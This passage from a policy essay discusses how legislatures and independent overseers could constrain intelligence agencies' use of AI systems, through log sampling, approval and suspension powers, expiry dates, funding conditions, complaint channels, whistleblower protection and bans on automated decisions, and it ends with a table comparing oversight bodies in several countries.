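Detailed logs cost money to store and are sensitive themselves, because they show whom the agency is interested in. They also contain far more than anyone could read, but inspectors can sample them. If the hypothetical model flags about 10,000 people as couriers, about 100 of them correctly, an inspector who examines 300 random flags will find about three correct ones, which is enough to refute a claim that the model is usually correct. To estimate the share of couriers the model misses, she can add 20 invented couriers to a copy of the database and count how many it detects.

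Only an inspector with technical training and a security clearance can run such tests. Companies pay these specialists much more than oversight bodies do, and even the Pentagon has struggled to fill its responsible-AI posts. A legislature could reserve a fixed share of each agency's AI spending for the overseer. One per cent of a hypothetical $100 million budget would pay for several inspectors, and the overseer could hire more as the agency's AI spending grew. Former agency staff would be the easiest to recruit, but a team made up only of them might be slow to question familiar practices.

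### Approval before use and the power to suspend

A stricter rule would bar agencies from using a high-risk system until an independent body had approved it. The body would examine the system's purpose, data and test results, and could set conditions, such as a maximum rate of false alarms. France already has a similar rule for algorithms that scan network traffic.

Requiring approval for each version of a model would cause delays, since commercial models change within weeks. American lawmakers have been pushing for faster review, and a House intelligence bill, H.R. 5167, has a section headed "Accelerating review of artificial intelligence capabilities for deployment" (Bill Sponsor). An overseer could instead approve a use. An agency with permission to translate intercepted Russian messages could then install a better translator after repeating the tests, but it would need new approval to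 profile the people who wrote them. This only works if the approved uses are narrow, because a use such as "analysing foreign intelligence" would cover almost anything.

The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026 would require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages. *Security Without a Blank Check*, by ARI, an American AI-policy group that supports the bill, describes two ways the bill limits delay. An agent could check without a warrant whether a person appears in the Section 702 database, and would need one only to read the messages. In an emergency that threatened death or serious injury, the agent could read the messages first and justify doing so to the FISA Court and Congress within 14 days. ARI argues that little evidence shows warrants would harm urgent work. In the Hasbajrami case, the searches took place over several months, and the judge found that the government had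 not explained how getting a warrant would have hindered it.

One case can't show how often a warrant would cause harmful delay. AI also makes the bill's distinction between checking and reading less clear, because a model can read every message and then give an agent only the conclusion that an American "appears" and is probably raising money. To prevent this, the warrant rule would have to cover any conclusion drawn from the messages as well as the messages themselves.

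An overseer that approves a system also needs the power to withdraw approval when the system goes wrong, and to suspend a single use while it investigates. Britain's commissioner achieved this indirectly when he threatened to refuse MI5 new warrants, and the CTIVD can now do it directly in some Dutch operations. Agencies fear that an inspector who doesn't know the whole operation will switch off a tool in the middle of an attack. To reduce that risk, the overseer could limit the order to the faulty function, and the agency could appeal to a judge within a day or two. Meanwhile a minister might keep the tool running for 48 hours, provided that she signed the decision and the judge later saw it. Having to explain each override would give the agency a reason to avoid them.

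### Expiry dates and budgets

If a power expires on a fixed date, an agency has to persuade lawmakers to renew it. The Dutch temporary law lasts four years, and several French powers over algorithms expire in 2029. Lawmakers can use the deadline to demand error rates or inspection results, but they often renew powers in a hurry.

Section 702 also shows that expiry may not stop collection at first, because the existing court approval keeps it going. ARI regards this as an opportunity for Congress to consider reforms without a deadline. But it also means the agencies have lost little so far by failing to win renewal. If lawmakers want an expiry date to work, they can shorten such transition periods and require the overseer's report several months before the vote. A government that failed to release a court ruling in time would then have to ask for renewal without it.

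Legislatures can apply more direct pressure through funding. They can refuse to fund a system until the agency has registered and tested it, and finance officials can check that more easily than they can judge proportionality. In 2003 the US Congress ended funding for most of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to detect terrorists by searching vast amounts of data. But lawmakers let some parts continue in the classified budget, and the journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that work on them had moved to a unit at the NSA. A budget condition therefore has to describe the prohibited use, because an agency can rename a programme or move it. A threat to withhold money might be credible for one new model, though it rarely would be for a whole agency.

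### Complaints and whistleblowers

People whom a model has secretly flagged usually can't prove it. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups because they couldn't show that the government had intercepted or would certainly intercept their messages. Britain's tribunal doesn't require such proof, and it can ask the agencies what they hold and examine the answer in secret. Bits of Freedom's success in the Netherlands shows that such a procedure can also correct a practice that affects many people who never complained.

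Agencies worry that terrorists would file complaints to find out whether they were being watched. The complaints body can give everyone the same answer unless it finds a breach, and sometimes even when it does. The United States does this for foreigners from approved countries, who can complain without proving they were watched and receive a reply that neither confirms nor denies surveillance. Giving Americans the same opportunity would be reasonable. The uniform reply is unsatisfying, however. A complaints body that relies on the agency to search its own files may also miss an AI system, but with access to the logs it could search for the complainant's name itself.

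Employees may know about a problem long before an overseer does, as they did at MI5. British law lets staff disclose information to the commissioner without breaching their duty of confidence. An effective whistleblowing law would also protect careers and security clearances and cover contractors, who often build and maintain the models. It should let people report a faulty model even if they can't name a law it breaks.

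A secure way for staff to report concerns to a cleared overseer makes it less likely that those who misunderstand an operation will reveal secrets, which is the usual worry. An employee whom nobody will hear may go to a newspaper instead. The agency's superiors must not control this reporting route. In 2019 an American intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence still withheld it from Congress at first, on the Justice Department's advice.

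### Banning some automated decisions

Besides requiring approval and inspection, lawmakers can ban particular uses of a system outright, as Privacy International has urged in Britain. Dutch law already forbids the intelligence agencies to take measures against someone solely because of an automated analysis. A clear ban spares inspectors from having to weigh the value of an operation against the intrusion.

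A ban on decisions based "solely" on automated processing, like the one in British data-protection law, is weak because an analyst's hasty approval is enough to avoid it. Lawmakers could require evidence that doesn't come from the model before an agency puts a person on a watchlist or recommends detention. For a suspected courier, that might be a witness's account or a payment that an analyst has traced. The analyst would have to record this evidence and could not cite the model's score as her reason.

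When a decision can cost someone their liberty, a person needs to be able to explain the reasons to a judge. Some defenders of automation would reply that people make mistakes too, and that a well-tested model may be less prejudiced than a tired officer. That may be true of particular tasks. A ban on leaving such decisions to a model need not stop the model from suggesting where to look. It also should not cover automatic defences against cyberattacks, which may have to act within seconds and usually block a computer rather than a person.

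How well a ban works also depends on who can grant exceptions. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security adopted a policy in October 2026 that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, even for prohibited uses. An agency that needs an exception should have to ask someone outside the agency, and the permission should expire.

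### The main mechanisms compared

The table applies the four conditions of constraint to existing mechanisms. Each entry describes what the law or contract provides, which an agency may not always follow.

| Mechanism | Does a rule cover the conduct? | Does an outsider learn of it? | Can the outsider rule on it? | Must the agency obey or pay a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not for national-security work | No duty to report exempt uses | Only if the exemption doesn't apply | Fines possible for uses within the Act |
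| European Convention on Human Rights | Yes, for intrusions; few specific rules on models | When someone brings a case | Yes | The state must comply, often years later |
| British commissioner and tribunal | Yes, for data and warrants; not for testing models | Through inspections and complaints | Yes | Yes, though the tribunal may refuse a remedy |
| French commission and Conseil d'État | Yes, for algorithms that scan network traffic | Before and during use | The commission advises; the court can bind | Yes |
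| Dutch TIB and CTIVD | Yes, for intrusive powers and some automated analysis | Yes, with direct access to systems | TIB yes; CTIVD in some procedures | Yes, where the decision is binding |
| German Independent Control Council | Yes, for the BND's technical surveillance abroad | Yes, but partners' systems may be closed to it | Yes | Yes |
| Canada's NSIRA | Yes, existing law on all security work | Yes, though access can be slow | It can only make findings | No |
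| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Yes, for counter-terrorism programmes | Partly, while it lacks a quorum | It can only advise | No |
| FISA Court | Yes, for Section 702 data | Mostly from the Justice Department | Yes | Yes, though the court rarely halts collection |
| US presidential memorandum NSPM-11 | Yes, in general terms | Only if auditors or Congress ask | Nobody outside the executive | Only discipline by superiors |
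| Homeland Security's AI inventory | Yes, outside national security systems | Partly, as the department classifies its own tools | No | Mainly public criticism |
| Supplier contracts | Yes, for uses that the contract prohibits | Rarely on classified networks | A court, if the supplier sues | It may lose the supplier |
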